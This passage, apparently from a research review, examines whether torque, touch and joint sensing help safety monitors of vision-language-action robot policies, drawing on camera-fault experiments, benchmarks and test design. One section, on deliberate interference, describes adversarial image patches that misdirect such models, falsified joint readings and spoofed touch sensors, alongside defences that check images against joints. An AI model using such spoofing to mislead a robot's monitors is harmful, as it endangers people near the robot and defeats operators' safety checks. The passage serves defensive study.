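Practical objections to force sensing are easier to establish. According to Chen and colleagues, a six-axis force-torque sensor can cost several thousand dollars before mounting and integration, and the soft surfaces of optical touch sensors may wear out. Zuo and colleagues point out that hard knocks can damage metal strain gauges. A force sensor's zero point can also drift with temperature and use, so someone has to recalibrate it. A drift of half a newton hardly affects a collision alarm set at 15 newtons, but it could make a gripper break a crisp.

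Systems that use only cameras still need calibration. A visual force estimate depends on the stiffness of the soft finger, which changes as the material ages. Zuo and colleagues have not yet accounted for this change.

Cameras also have an advantage in training data. People have recorded vast amounts of video, but almost none of it has matching force readings, so a monitor that needs torque or touch has far fewer examples to learn from. Records of accidents are even rarer. Hanai and colleagues knew of no dataset that recorded the forces between objects in cluttered scenes, so they generated their own in simulation.

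Raw body readings transfer poorly between robots because the same joint angle or motor current means something different on another arm. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* also reports a test in which shirt-folding policies were moved from one two-armed robot to another. After 5,000 further training steps, the image-only policy succeeded in 70% of trials, compared with 33% for the policy that also received body readings. After 10,000 steps, the gap had narrowed to 97% versus 77%.

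Motor signals differ between robots, but converting them into common units avoids part of this problem. In *Minimalist Compliance Control*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimated outside forces from motor signals and the robot's geometry. They tested the method on an arm, a hand and a humanoid, and a force in newtons means the same thing on all three.

Cost is also a weak argument against position encoders. Most arms already have them, because the controller needs joint positions to move the arm, and a monitor can usually read the same values at no extra cost. Calibrated force sensing is much less common. The da Vinci 5 surgical robot, for example, has it built in, but earlier da Vinci systems don't. A hospital with an older model may realistically have to choose between a camera estimate that is off by a newton or so and no force estimate at all.

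## What happens when the cameras fail

Predicting safety from vision alone requires working cameras. A hand can cover a lens, the lights can go out, or a video link can keep delivering the same picture after the robot has moved. A joint encoder needs neither light nor a clear view, so it may still work when the camera doesn't. This is a second reason to use internal sensing, even where the extra readings add almost nothing in normal conditions.

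In the earlier example of a joint whose angle alone determined safety, the encoder added nothing while the camera worked. If the image goes black, the encoder supplies the full bit of information about safety. If one image in 1,000 is black, the encoder adds only 0.001 bits on average, and an ablation on recordings without faults would find no benefit. Researchers can measure this benefit only by making the camera fail on purpose.

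### Independent and common-cause failures

Two sensors fail independently if the failure of one doesn't change the probability that the other fails. A common-cause failure is a single event that disables both. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) lists possible sources, including a shared power supply, communication network, software process or maintenance procedure.

Suppose a camera monitor and a torque monitor can each detect an arm pressing against a wall, and each fails on 1% of the occasions when the robot needs it. If the failures are independent, both monitors fail together on 0.01 × 0.01 of those occasions, or 1 in 10,000. Now let a shared cause disable both with probability c, and let q be the probability that each monitor fails for its own reasons when the shared cause is absent. Then

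P(both fail) = c + (1 − c)q²

Engineers often describe shared causes with the beta factor, the fraction of each component's failures caused by events that disable the whole group. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), typical values are 1% to 10% for well-designed equipment, and higher when the components share their environment, design or maintenance. Each monitor's total failure probability is 1% throughout the table.

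| Beta factor | Both fail, per 10,000 occasions | Improvement over one monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 100 times |
| 1% | 2 | 50 times |
| 10% | 11 | 9 times |
| 50% | 50 | 2 times |
| 100% | 100 | None |

At a beta factor of 10%, the shared cause accounts for more than 90% of the cases where both monitors fail, so making either monitor more reliable on its own would hardly help.

A camera and a torque sensor share fewer causes of failure than two cameras do, since darkness affects only cameras. But *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that using different sensor principles reduces shared weaknesses without removing them. If both readings pass through one computer, both are lost when that computer crashes. A neural network that combines the readings can also let one sensor's failure affect the other, because a faulty image may change how the network uses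 an accurate torque reading.

### Black images and frozen images

In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested what robots do when one of two cameras fails. They took two VLA models, π0.5 from Physical Intelligence and GR00T from NVIDIA, and trained one version of each with proprioception and one without. In the simulated tests, proprioception meant the position and orientation of the robot's hand and the positions of its two fingers, but not torque or touch.

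One camera viewed the whole scene and the other was on the wrist. In a blackout, one camera's image turned black. In a freeze, the policy kept receiving that camera's image from the moment the fault began. In both cases, the other camera worked normally.

With both cameras working, all four policies succeeded in 93% to 99% of simulated runs, so proprioception made little difference. When the scene image was black, π0.5 succeeded in 29% of runs with proprioception and 9% without, and GR00T in 52% and 34%. When the wrist image was black, π0.5 succeeded in 13% of runs with proprioception and 2% without, and GR00T in 12% and 0%. When either camera froze, no policy succeeded in more than 10% of runs.

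A failed task isn't necessarily dangerous, so Suh and colleagues also measured physical events in 150 simulated runs per condition. The table shows the percentage of runs with each event when the wrist camera failed.

| Event and fault | π0.5 with proprioception | π0.5 without | GR00T with proprioception | GR00T without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint over its speed limit, image black from the start | 0.0 | 21.3 | 3.3 | 18.0 |
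| Joint over its speed limit, image frozen from the start | 38.0 | 65.3 | 82.0 | 90.0 |
| Object dropped, image black after the gripper closed | 4.0 | 28.7 | 6.7 | 42.7 |
| Object dropped, image frozen after the gripper closed | 2.0 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 6.7 |

With working cameras, no joint exceeded its speed limit and at most 2% of runs included a drop. Proprioception also helped keep joints away from the ends of their range. When the wrist image was black from the start, GR00T came close to a joint limit in 20.7% of runs with proprioception and 75.3% without it.

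The finger positions probably explain much of the difference in drops. Fingers that stop partway closed are evidence that the gripper is holding something, even if the wrist image is black. When Suh and colleagues blacked out both cameras at fixed moments in the task, π0.5's gripper commands stayed closer to normal with proprioception than without it.

Longer runs may explain some of the difference. Policies without proprioception rarely finished the task, so they had more time to drop the object. The median π0.5 run with a black wrist image lasted 220 steps without proprioception and 132 with it. GR00T's medians were closer, at 220 and about 184, yet drops still rose more than sixfold without proprioception, so run length can't be the main explanation. A larger uncertainty is that Suh and colleagues trained each version only once, and retraining might give different rates.

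### Why a frozen image is more deceptive

The two faults differed greatly in ways that the low success rates did not show. The figures below are for π0.5 with proprioception when the wrist camera failed at the start.

| | Black image | Frozen image |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with contact between the robot and a non-target object | 1.4% | 19.5% |
| Runs in which a non-target object moved more than 2 cm | 5.3% | 42.7% |
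| Runs with a force above 100 newtons for at least five steps | 0% | 36% |

Unlike a black image, a frozen image still shows the scene, but as it was at an earlier moment. Suppose it shows a cup 10 centimetres from the gripper. The policy moves the arm forward, but the image still shows the same gap, so the policy moves the arm forward again. This can continue until the arm hits something or a joint reaches its limit.

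The robot's commands look normal at first. Suh and colleagues compared the direction of these commands with the direction of commands given under normal images, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. With a frozen wrist image, the median was at least 0.99 during the first second but close to zero between 2.5 and 4 seconds. A monitor that looked only for unusual commands would therefore have little to detect in the first second, even though the image was already out of date.

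Proprioception did not reduce every risk. With the wrist image frozen from the start, π0.5 touched non-target objects in 19.5% of steps with proprioception, compared with 12.6% without it. Run length doesn't explain this, because nearly all of these runs failed and the difference was already present in the first 105 steps (12.0% against 5.9%). Current body readings may have let the policy carry on with the task, so that the arm spent longer among the objects, but Suh and colleagues did not test this. The contact measure also includes some intended contact, such as with the support on which the robot places an object.

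### What joint state can and cannot restore

To find out which missing information proprioception replaces, Suh and colleagues hid parts of the simulated scene from one camera. The hidden parts were still physically present and visible to the other camera. The table gives success rates when they hid parts from the wrist camera.

| Hidden from the wrist camera | π0.5 with proprioception | π0.5 without | GR00T with proprioception | GR00T without |
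|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| The robot's fingers | 59% | 25% | 88% | 13% |
| The whole robot | 49% | 7% | 73% | 5% |
| All objects | 3% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

Joint angles can replace a picture of the robot because they determine where the gripper is, but they don't determine where someone has put a cup. When the objects were hidden, proprioception slightly reduced accidental contact, from 12.6% to 9.5% of steps for π0.5, but didn't improve task success. Torque or touch readings might help locate an object once the robot has reached it, but neither policy received them.

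The policies made little use of the scene camera, even though it still showed the objects. This suggests that some of the performance loss came from how the networks had learned to use their inputs. Suh and colleagues tested this by retraining π0.5 with one camera's image blacked out in 20% of the training samples.

| π0.5 after training with blackouts | With proprioception | Without proprioception |
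|---|---|---|
| Scene image black | 94% | 91% |
| Scene image frozen | 53% | 38% |
| Wrist image black | 73% | 53% |
| Wrist image frozen | 30% | 0% |

After retraining, proprioception made little difference when the scene image was black. The earlier loss was therefore largely a training problem rather than the result of a missing sensor, and retraining is cheaper than new hardware. For the wrist camera, retraining and proprioception together worked better than retraining alone. But retraining also increased some risks. Without proprioception, it raised accidental contact from 5.9% to 10.0% of steps when the wrist image was frozen.

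The real-arm trials used π0.5 to put a block in a bowl with a WidowX arm, with ten trials per condition. With proprioception, the arm succeeded in nine trials with a black scene image and five with a frozen one. Without proprioception, it succeeded in none. The nine successes with a black scene image include two in which the arm touched something else. The arm failed every trial with a wrist-camera fault, with or without proprioception, but during wrist blackouts its median closest approach to a joint limit was about 10 degrees with proprioception and 0.4 degrees without.

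All of these experiments change what the policy receives, and none tests a separate safety monitor. A monitor that reads the joint encoders could detect any joint that exceeded its speed limit, even if the policy ignored proprioception. The results show that a policy often behaves better during a camera fault when it has body readings, but they don't measure how many accidents a monitor would prevent.

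### Checking the image against the joints

A monitor can use joint readings to judge whether the camera image is current. If the encoders show that the gripper has moved 5 centimetres but it hasn't moved in the image, the image is probably old. If neither has moved, the robot may have paused. The image alone can't always distinguish an old image from a paused robot.

In *ActFovea*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a four-step safeguard on this principle for π0, a predecessor of π0.5.

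1. From the joint readings, the robot's geometry and the recent commands, the software calculates where the gripper should appear in each image and how it should move.
2. It compares this with the position and movement in the image. It also checks the image's timestamp and looks for repeated frames.
3. It combines these comparisons into a risk score and classifies the fault.
4. If the fault seems recoverable, the software corrects the image or shortens the planned movement, and checks the resulting commands. If the images stay frozen, it stops the arm.

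The tests covered 40 simulated tasks, with 2,000 runs per condition. In the delay test, the images were three frames behind the joint readings. In the overlay test, a pattern covered part of each image. In the drift test, the planned movements gradually went off course.

| Disturbance | Success without the safeguard | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed images | 76.2% | 86.0% |
| Pattern over part of the image | 49.3% | 90.3% |
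| Drifting movements | 83.1% | 90.1% |

Without any disturbance, the success rate stayed at about 93%, so false alarms did little harm to the task. When the images froze completely, the safeguard stopped the robot in all 2,000 runs, after an average of two more small actions. With the stopping rule switched off, the robot took about 259 more actions after the software detected the freeze.

ActFovea's advantage over a simpler safeguard is smaller than the published scores suggest. The simpler safeguard paused the robot whenever images were old or repeated, without using joint data. When images froze, it held the robot still in 97% of its decisions, but Yu and colleagues counted every run as unprotected because the robot never formally ended the task. Its real weakness was delayed images, which made it pause continuously and reduced success to zero. ActFovea could distinguish a short delay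 from a complete freeze and let the robot continue through the delay.

It is unclear how much of this depended on proprioception, because none of the ablations removed the joint readings. The largest gain, on the overlaid images, probably depended little on them, since the software found the pattern in the images and repaired the damage using an earlier clean frame. All the tests were in simulation, where the robot's geometry and camera position are known exactly. Stopping the arm also doesn't always prevent harm, as the earlier example of a pan over a flame shows.

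### Deliberate interference

Some attacks on VLA models place a pattern in the camera's view that makes the robot move wrongly. In Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, the defence again starts from the joints. The software calculates which parts of the image the robot should occupy, then finds the parts that the VLA model's visual features represent as robot-like. The mismatch between the two is

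D = √(Σ wₖdₖ²)

where wₖ is the share of the robot-like evidence in image cell k, and dₖ is the distance from that cell to the nearest one where the robot should be. If 90% of the evidence is in the right place and 10% is ten cells away, D is √(0.1 × 100), or about 3.2 cells. A larger D than usual raises an alarm.

The method detected 97.8% of attacked images for one VLA model and 93.8% for another, using thresholds set without any examples of attacks. It raised false alarms on 1.7% and 0.9% of normal images. The robot responds to an alarm by ignoring the suspicious part of the image instead of stopping, and its success on normal tasks hardly changed. On a real arm, an attack reduced successes from 19 of 20 trials to 5. The defence detected the attack in all 20 trials and raised successes back up to 16.

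Vision-only detectors did nearly as well as the method that used joint readings against most of the patterns, and on one of the two models the best of them did slightly better. Proprioception made the clearest difference when the image contained a second, natural-looking robot arm. In that case, the best vision-only detector had an AUROC of 0.78 on one model and 0.71 on the other, compared with 0.97 and 0.95 for the method that used joint readings. The joint readings showed that the robot's own arm was not where the extra one appeared.

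The same check can detect an ordinary fault. When Wang and colleagues rotated the camera's view by 5 degrees, as a knock might do, the AUROC was about 0.95. But the method can miss an attack that changes how the model perceives an object without changing how the robot looks, because joint readings don't include the object's position and so can't be used to check it.

The defence also assumes that the joint readings are genuine. *ViSTR-GP* (2025) assumes they may be false and checks the encoders against an overhead camera that the robot's controller cannot control. In tests on a real factory-style robot, the reported joint angles came from an earlier normal cycle while the arm actually moved 0.2 to 5 centimetres too low. The camera check raised frequent alarms soon after the deception began, even when the arm was only 0.2 centimetres too low. Its joint-angle estimates were off by about 2 degrees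 on average, so it probably detected such small changes only because the arm repeated one routine and the normal errors were predictable.

If a camera and an encoder disagree, that alone doesn't show which is wrong. Suppose the true position is x, the camera gives x + a and the encoder gives x + b. Comparing them gives only the difference, a − b. This can reveal a fault in either source, but if the same error affects both, the difference is zero and the fault goes undetected. A third independent reading can help identify the faulty source.

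A third reading, from touch, can also be wrong. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *PhantomTac* that interference can make a magnetic touch sensor report a false force, causing a robot to crush or drop an object. They propose comparing touch with other sensors as a defence. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) surveys similar checks for motion sensors, including fitting one robot with different kinds of inertial unit.

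Such checks make an attack harder, because the attacker has to alter several readings in a physically consistent way. But *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) cites a proof that, under certain mathematical conditions, someone can falsify the data of a remotely controlled arm without any detectable inconsistency. *ViSTR-GP* suggests adding an independent physical signal such as motor current. But if that signal reaches the monitor through the same controller as the joint angles, one intrusion could falsify both.

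## What would show that a sensor closes the gap

A torque or touch sensor makes a robot safer only if the robot's monitor misses fewer hazards with the sensor than without it. The safety gap is the share of hazards that a vision-only monitor misses minus the share that a stated reference misses. The reference could be a monitor that reads a simulator's exact state, or a careful person such as the expert who judged the TouchSafeBench clips. The monitors and the reference all need the same false-alarm rate, because any of them can miss fewer hazards by warning more often. They also need the same minimum warning time, so an alarm that comes too late counts as a miss.

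Closure is the share of this gap that the added sensor removes. If m is the share of hazards missed, then

closure = (m with vision − m with vision and sensor) / (m with vision − m of the reference)

Suppose testers simulate 200 episodes in which a robot presses too hard against an obstacle. They tune each monitor to give false alarms in 5% of safe episodes and require a warning at least 0.3 seconds before the force passes its limit.

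| Monitor | Hazards missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Vision only | 20 of 200 | 10% |
| Vision and joint torque | 11 of 200 | 5.5% |
| Reference with exact contact forces | 4 of 200 | 2% |

The gap is 8 percentage points and torque sensing closes 4.5 of them, so closure is 56%. With a reference that missed nothing, the same results would give 45%, so a closure figure means little unless the reference is stated. Closure is negative if the sensor makes the monitor worse.

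Researchers can also hold the misses equal and compare false alarms. In the rice experiment by Kim and colleagues, where both filters had the same spill rate, the colour filter blocked 82% of harmless pours and the filter with touch blocked 40%. A filter with perfect information about each bottle's contents would block none, so adding touch closed 42 of the 82 percentage points, about half the gap.

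### A fair vision-only baseline

How much a touch sensor adds depends on which cameras the robot already has. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* measured this by varying touch and the wrist camera separately, with 60 trials per combination. Every policy also had one camera on the whole scene and one with a first-person view.

| Task | Gain in success from touch, no wrist camera | Gain from touch, with wrist camera |
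|---|---|---|
| Taking a marker out of an opaque bag | 60 points | 22 points |
| Inserting a plug | 32 points | 17 points |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 50 points | 18 points |

A study that left out the wrist camera would have made touch look two to three times as valuable. A fair safety test would therefore give the vision-only monitor the best current model, several views and a few seconds of earlier frames.

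Each version of the monitor should also have the same training data, model size and amount of tuning. One way to equalise size is to keep the sensor's input in the vision-only network and fill it with zeros, as Kim and colleagues did for rice. Tuning is easier to overlook. For the plug task, the tactile study used the same procedure for all four combinations, comparing three saved checkpoints of each policy in ten physical trials per checkpoint, and left those trials out of the final scores.

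The training data should also include the situations that a robot with a working filter gets into, since it stops or turns away earlier. Yoo and colleagues recorded 800 simulated journeys without a filter and 800 with the teacher's filter for every place and navigation policy.

Differences in the robot's controls can also look like the effect of a sensor. In *SoftVTBench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how gently simulated robots handle soft objects. They warn that an apparent benefit of touch can come from finer control of the gripper. A gripper that can only open or close cannot squeeze gently, whether or not it has a touch sensor. They therefore recorded each gripper command in both a coarse and a fine form, so that researchers can vary control and touch separately. Labels need checking too. In the benchmark's early version, also called *SoftVTBench* (2026), the "vision-only"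 policy also received the robot's proprioceptive state, so the comparison measured what touch added to vision and proprioception together.

The comparison should also be fair to the monitor that uses both inputs. According to *Learning When to See and When to Feel* (2026), simply joining force readings to image features can lower performance because force sensors are noisy. Testers should try several ways of combining the inputs, and the same number of versions of the vision-only monitor.

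A third monitor should use the sensor alone. If it does as well as the monitor with both inputs, the cameras add nothing for that hazard. If its predictions are almost perfect, the testers should check whether the same sensor produced the labels.

### Testing whether the readings matter

An extra input can change how a network trains even if it carries no information. To rule this out, testers can replace the real readings in three ways.

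| Replacement | What stays the same | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Number of inputs and network size | All information from the sensor |
| Readings from a different episode | Realistic values and patterns | The link to the present episode |
| Readings from the same episode, one second late | Slowly changing facts, such as a bottle's weight | The timing of sudden events, such as a slip |

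If a monitor works as well with late readings as with current ones, the sensor's speed is not the reason it helps.

Testers can replace the sensor's readings after training or retrain the network with the replaced readings. Replacing them after training shows whether the network relies on the sensor, but the network may fail only because the input differs from its training data, even if the images contained the same information. Retraining lets the network adapt, so it is the better measure of what the readings add.

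In *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks*, Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) retrained policies with noise in place of force readings. One design's success at inserting a key fell from 60% to 5%. Another design with the same force sensor showed no significant change on any of three tasks, which suggests that it made little use of the readings.

The test should also use tasks and robots that were absent from training. Holding back a random tenth of the clips isn't enough, because the training set will still contain other clips of the same tasks. Jing and colleagues found that touch had mixed effects under familiar conditions, but when they changed the lighting or the objects' weight or stiffness, touch raised task success in all six comparisons. In five of the six, it also raised the share of runs that succeeded without deforming the object too much.

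Testers should make both kinds of sensor fail during some trials. They can black out or freeze a camera, as Suh and colleagues did, and make a force sensor drift, stick at one value or disconnect. The trials should also include routine maintenance, because the touch pads in the wrist-camera study gave different baseline readings after they were replaced.

Finally, testers should let the monitor control a working robot and count both harm and lost work. They should record harm by type, because a single total can hide a shift from one type to another. In *RoboTacDex* (2026), touch did not improve a humanoid's success at unscrewing a bottle cap, but it changed how the humanoid typically failed. When it failed without touch, the hand typically spun without engaging the cap. With touch, it more often got stuck or failed to adjust its grip. A stuck hand may keep pressing, which could be a greater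 safety concern than spinning freely.

### When the label comes from the sensor

Label leakage occurs when a monitor reads the same sensor that was used to define what counts as dangerous. The monitor then scores better partly because its own sensor determined the labels, as happened with the thermal camera in the wax experiment.

Suppose testers call a movement unsafe when a wrist sensor reads more than 50 newtons. The sensor is badly calibrated, so 5% of the labels are wrong. A monitor that reads this sensor can match every label and score 100%, although it is wrong about 5% of the movements. A camera monitor that judged every movement correctly would score only 95%, so the test would rank the less accurate monitor higher.

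Leakage can favour cameras too. Kim and colleagues labelled a spill when more than five grains of rice were visible in the colour image. A camera monitor that detects current spills therefore receives the same image that determined the label. Forecasts are less affected because their labels come from later images.

Agreement among annotators doesn't solve the problem. The six people who labelled failures for Dong and colleagues differed by only 50 milliseconds on average about when a failure began, but all six had seen the sensor signals that the method uses.

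The remedy is to record harm with instruments whose data no monitor receives. A force plate under an object measures how hard the robot presses. Motion capture records how close the robot came to a person and whether it moved something it should have left alone. Recording damage can be as simple as weighing spilled rice or counting broken eggs. The instruments need their own calibration, and their clocks have to match the robot's. If the robot is moving at 0.25 metres per second, a clock error of 40 milliseconds puts its recorded position off by a centimetre.

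Jing and colleagues built this separation into their simulation. The policy receives images, touch, body state and instructions, while the evaluator reads the exact position of points throughout the soft object. The evaluator subtracts the object's overall movement and measures how far its shape has changed. Before training any policy, the team closed the gripper on each object by different amounts to set its limit. In all 12 combinations of policy and task set tested under familiar conditions, some runs completed the task but squeezed the object too much. These runs made up 0.7% to 24% of the successes.

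In a simulated record, the touch readings and the damage both come from the same simulated contact, so the sensor may look more reliable than it would on a real robot.

### Two benchmarks that separate success from safety

*SafeVLA-Bench* adds safety scores to two existing sets of simulated tasks, one on a tabletop and one in a kitchen. It leaves the tasks unchanged and checks each run against rules with fixed limits.

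| What the benchmark checks | Limit |
|---|---|
| Force of the arm on furniture, of a held object on furniture, and of any contact | 200 newtons |
| Movement of an object that the robot should leave alone | 5 millimetres |
| Tilt of a held object | 15 degrees |
| Downward slip of a held object | 2 centimetres |
| Torque at any joint | 87 newton-metres |
| Contact between parts of the arm | None allowed |

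The software applies only the rules that suit the task. It ignores tilt, for example, when the robot has to slide a wine bottle into a rack. It also scores how serious the worst violation was:

severity = min(1, amount over the limit / distance from the limit to a "severe" level)

The severe level for force is 400 newtons, so a contact of 300 newtons scores 0.5 and one of 201 newtons scores 0.005.

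Task success was a poor guide to safety. Fifteen of the 18 tabletop policies completed more than 90% of their tasks, yet each broke at least one rule in 18% to 28% of its runs. In the kitchen, each policy broke a rule in 38% to 56% of its successful runs.

| Tasks and policy | Successful runs | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop, OpenVLA-7B | 69.4% | 77.4% |
| Tabletop, GR00T-N1.7 | 94.2% | 72.0% |
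| Tabletop, VLA-Adapter | 97.6% | 82.0% |
| Kitchen, GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | 43.1% | 52.0% |
| Kitchen, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 50.1% |

Robots broke a rule in 58% of failed runs and 22% of successful ones. Some violations may be due more to the rules than to the policies. When robots moved an item from a drawer to the counter, every successful run of every policy broke a rule, so the task may be impossible within the limits.

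The recordings also suggest that excessive force is hard to forecast. Half of the tabletop runs that broke a force limit never exceeded it for more than one control step in a row, and the margin of safety showed little gradual decline beforehand.

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds hazards into the tasks. Its 66 simulated scenarios include hot pans, fragile objects and narrow gaps between two arms. Five of the full scheme's 13 hazard categories are physical, and the rest concern misleading instructions or degraded images. Every run falls into one of four groups.

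| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% |
| DP | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% |

The most successful policy was also the safest here, unlike in the kitchen tasks. The benchmark has a warning zone just inside each limit and measures how long the robot stays in it. In one run, a robot successfully lifted a pot but spent 62% of the time inside a warning zone or past a limit. It was in the heat warning zone for about 40% of the run but never crossed the heat limit, so a count of violations would have missed this exposure.

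Heat was the hardest physical category. ACT succeeded safely in 12% of those runs, compared with 27% of runs where the main risk was doing things in the wrong order. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to weak spatial reasoning, because the robot had to keep its distance from something hot. All the policies had several cameras and proprioception but no thermal camera, so the result doesn't show whether a heat sensor would have helped.

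Neither benchmark compares a policy or monitor with and without an internal sensor. Both provide a way to score such a comparison, but *SafeVLA-Bench* also shows how hard that scoring is on real hardware. Its pilot used the SO-101, a cheap arm with no torque sensors in its joints and no force sensor at its wrist. The motors report a load, but nobody had calibrated the readings. The researchers therefore dropped all three force rules and the joint-torque rule. They used video to judge only whether the robot disturbed other objects and kept a stable grip.

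In the pilot, 26 of 40 runs succeeded, but 4 of those 26 were unsafe because the object slipped or fell before the intended release. With so few runs, the true share of unsafe successes could be from about 6% to 34%. The pilot could not measure excessive force, so testing for that hazard on a similar arm would need a separate force plate.

### How many dangerous episodes a test needs

Suppose a sensor really does cut missed hazards from 10% to 5%. Testers usually want an 80% chance of detecting such an effect, known as 80% power, and a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no effect. If each monitor faces different episodes, the number of hazardous episodes per monitor is

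n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95] / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

If only one ordinary episode in 20 is hazardous, testers would have to record about 8,600 episodes for each monitor. Staging the hazards is quicker, but testers then have to report results for each type of hazard separately, because the mix of staged hazards won't match the mix in real work.

Comparing two monitors on the same recordings usually takes far fewer episodes than running them on separate ones. Only episodes where one monitor is right and the other is wrong help show which is better, so the number needed depends on how often they disagree.

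| Only vision and sensor catches it | Only vision catches it | Shared episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | About 155 |
| 6% | 1% | About 220 |
| 9.5% | 4.5% | About 440 |

The last row assumes that the two monitors make their mistakes independently. Even then, one set of 440 episodes replaces two sets of 430.

McNemar's test uses the cases where two monitors disagree and assumes that, if they are equally good, each is equally likely to be right. Wang and colleagues used it to compare their human expert with the models on the same clips. In the earlier example of 200 episodes, suppose torque sensing catches 12 hazards that vision misses, and vision catches 3 that torque sensing misses. If the sensor made no difference, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be 3.5%. An unpaired test on the same totals gives about 9%, which most researchers would not call significant.

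Even a statistically significant improvement can leave it very uncertain how much of the gap a sensor closes. In this example, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from 0.8 to 8.2 percentage points. If the gap is 8 points, torque sensing might have closed anywhere from a tenth of it to all of it, and uncertainty about the size of the gap widens that range further.

Two models can have similar overall scores but disagree on individual cases. On recorded rice pours, the colour model had an F1 score of 0.988 and the model with touch had 0.991. They disagreed in only about 1% of cases, and the model with touch was right in three-quarters of those. When the disagreement involved a real spill, it was right only about 61% of the time. Testers can also use the disagreements to choose which recordings to watch.

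Pairing works less well once the robot responds to alarms, because a single stop changes the rest of the run. Testers can still start each pair of runs from the same position. They should also count episodes instead of frames, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

Two monitors with equal scores may not be equally safe. Both rice filters spilled in 7 of 50 trials with a full bottle, but the 95% interval for each true rate runs from 6% to 27%. A perfect record has limits too. If a monitor fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of

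p ≈ 3/n

The wax filter with a thermal camera had no failures in 20 trials, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at about 15%. Showing that a monitor fails less than once in 1,000 hazards requires about 3,000 hazards in a row without a failure.

A sensor study should train each version several times, because chance differences between training runs add uncertainty that extra test trials can't remove. *SafeVLA-Bench* reports three runs of further training for one policy, using examples of safe and unsafe successes. The share of trials without a violation rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8% across the three runs, and to 94.5% in the best one.

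Researchers who test many tasks and sensors also need to correct for the number of comparisons. The wrist-camera study made six comparisons for each of its three main tasks and corrected for them with Holm's method. This method requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/6, or about 0.008, the next below 0.05/5, and so on.

### Results that would count against internal sensing

A single small or insignificant gain is weak evidence against a sensor. These results would be stronger evidence:

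- Closure is close to zero, and its confidence interval is narrow enough to exclude a useful improvement.
- The monitor works just as well after retraining with noise or with readings from other episodes.
- The benefit disappears when an independent instrument supplies the labels.
- A second camera, a timer or a slower movement closes as much of the gap at lower cost.
- The benefit reverses on new tasks or robots, or a faulty sensor causes more harm than a working one prevents.
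- The monitor misses fewer hazards in recordings, but a robot that acts on its warnings causes just as much harm or completes much less work.

Each result would apply only to the hazard the researchers tested. For example, Yoo and colleagues' camera-based filter avoided collisions almost as well as its teacher, which leaves little for another sensor to improve on those journeys. That result doesn't show whether another sensor would help a robot control how hard it grips a cup.

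### Which controls the main studies used

The table covers studies that compared versions with and without internal readings. "Same model" allows for the extra input itself.

| Study | Same data and model | Noise control | Independent record of harm | New tasks or robots | Faults | Harm counted while the robot acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, rice | Yes | No | Partly, from colour images | No | No | Yes |
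| Ribeiro and colleagues | Same data, deeper network | No | Not reported | No | No | No |
| Dong and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Full system only | No | No |
| Suh and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, in simulation | No | Cameras only | Yes |
| *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* | Yes | No | No, task success only | No | No | No |
| Parés-Morlans and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, task success only | No | No | No |
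| Jing and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, in simulation | New lighting, weights and stiffness | No | Yes |

No study used every control, and only the first three tested a monitor or failure detector instead of a policy. The rice experiment may be the easiest to complete, because it already counts both spills and refused pours on a real robot. Swapping the touch readings between full and empty bottles would test whether the filter relies on them. Weighing the spilled rice would give a label that doesn't depend on the camera.
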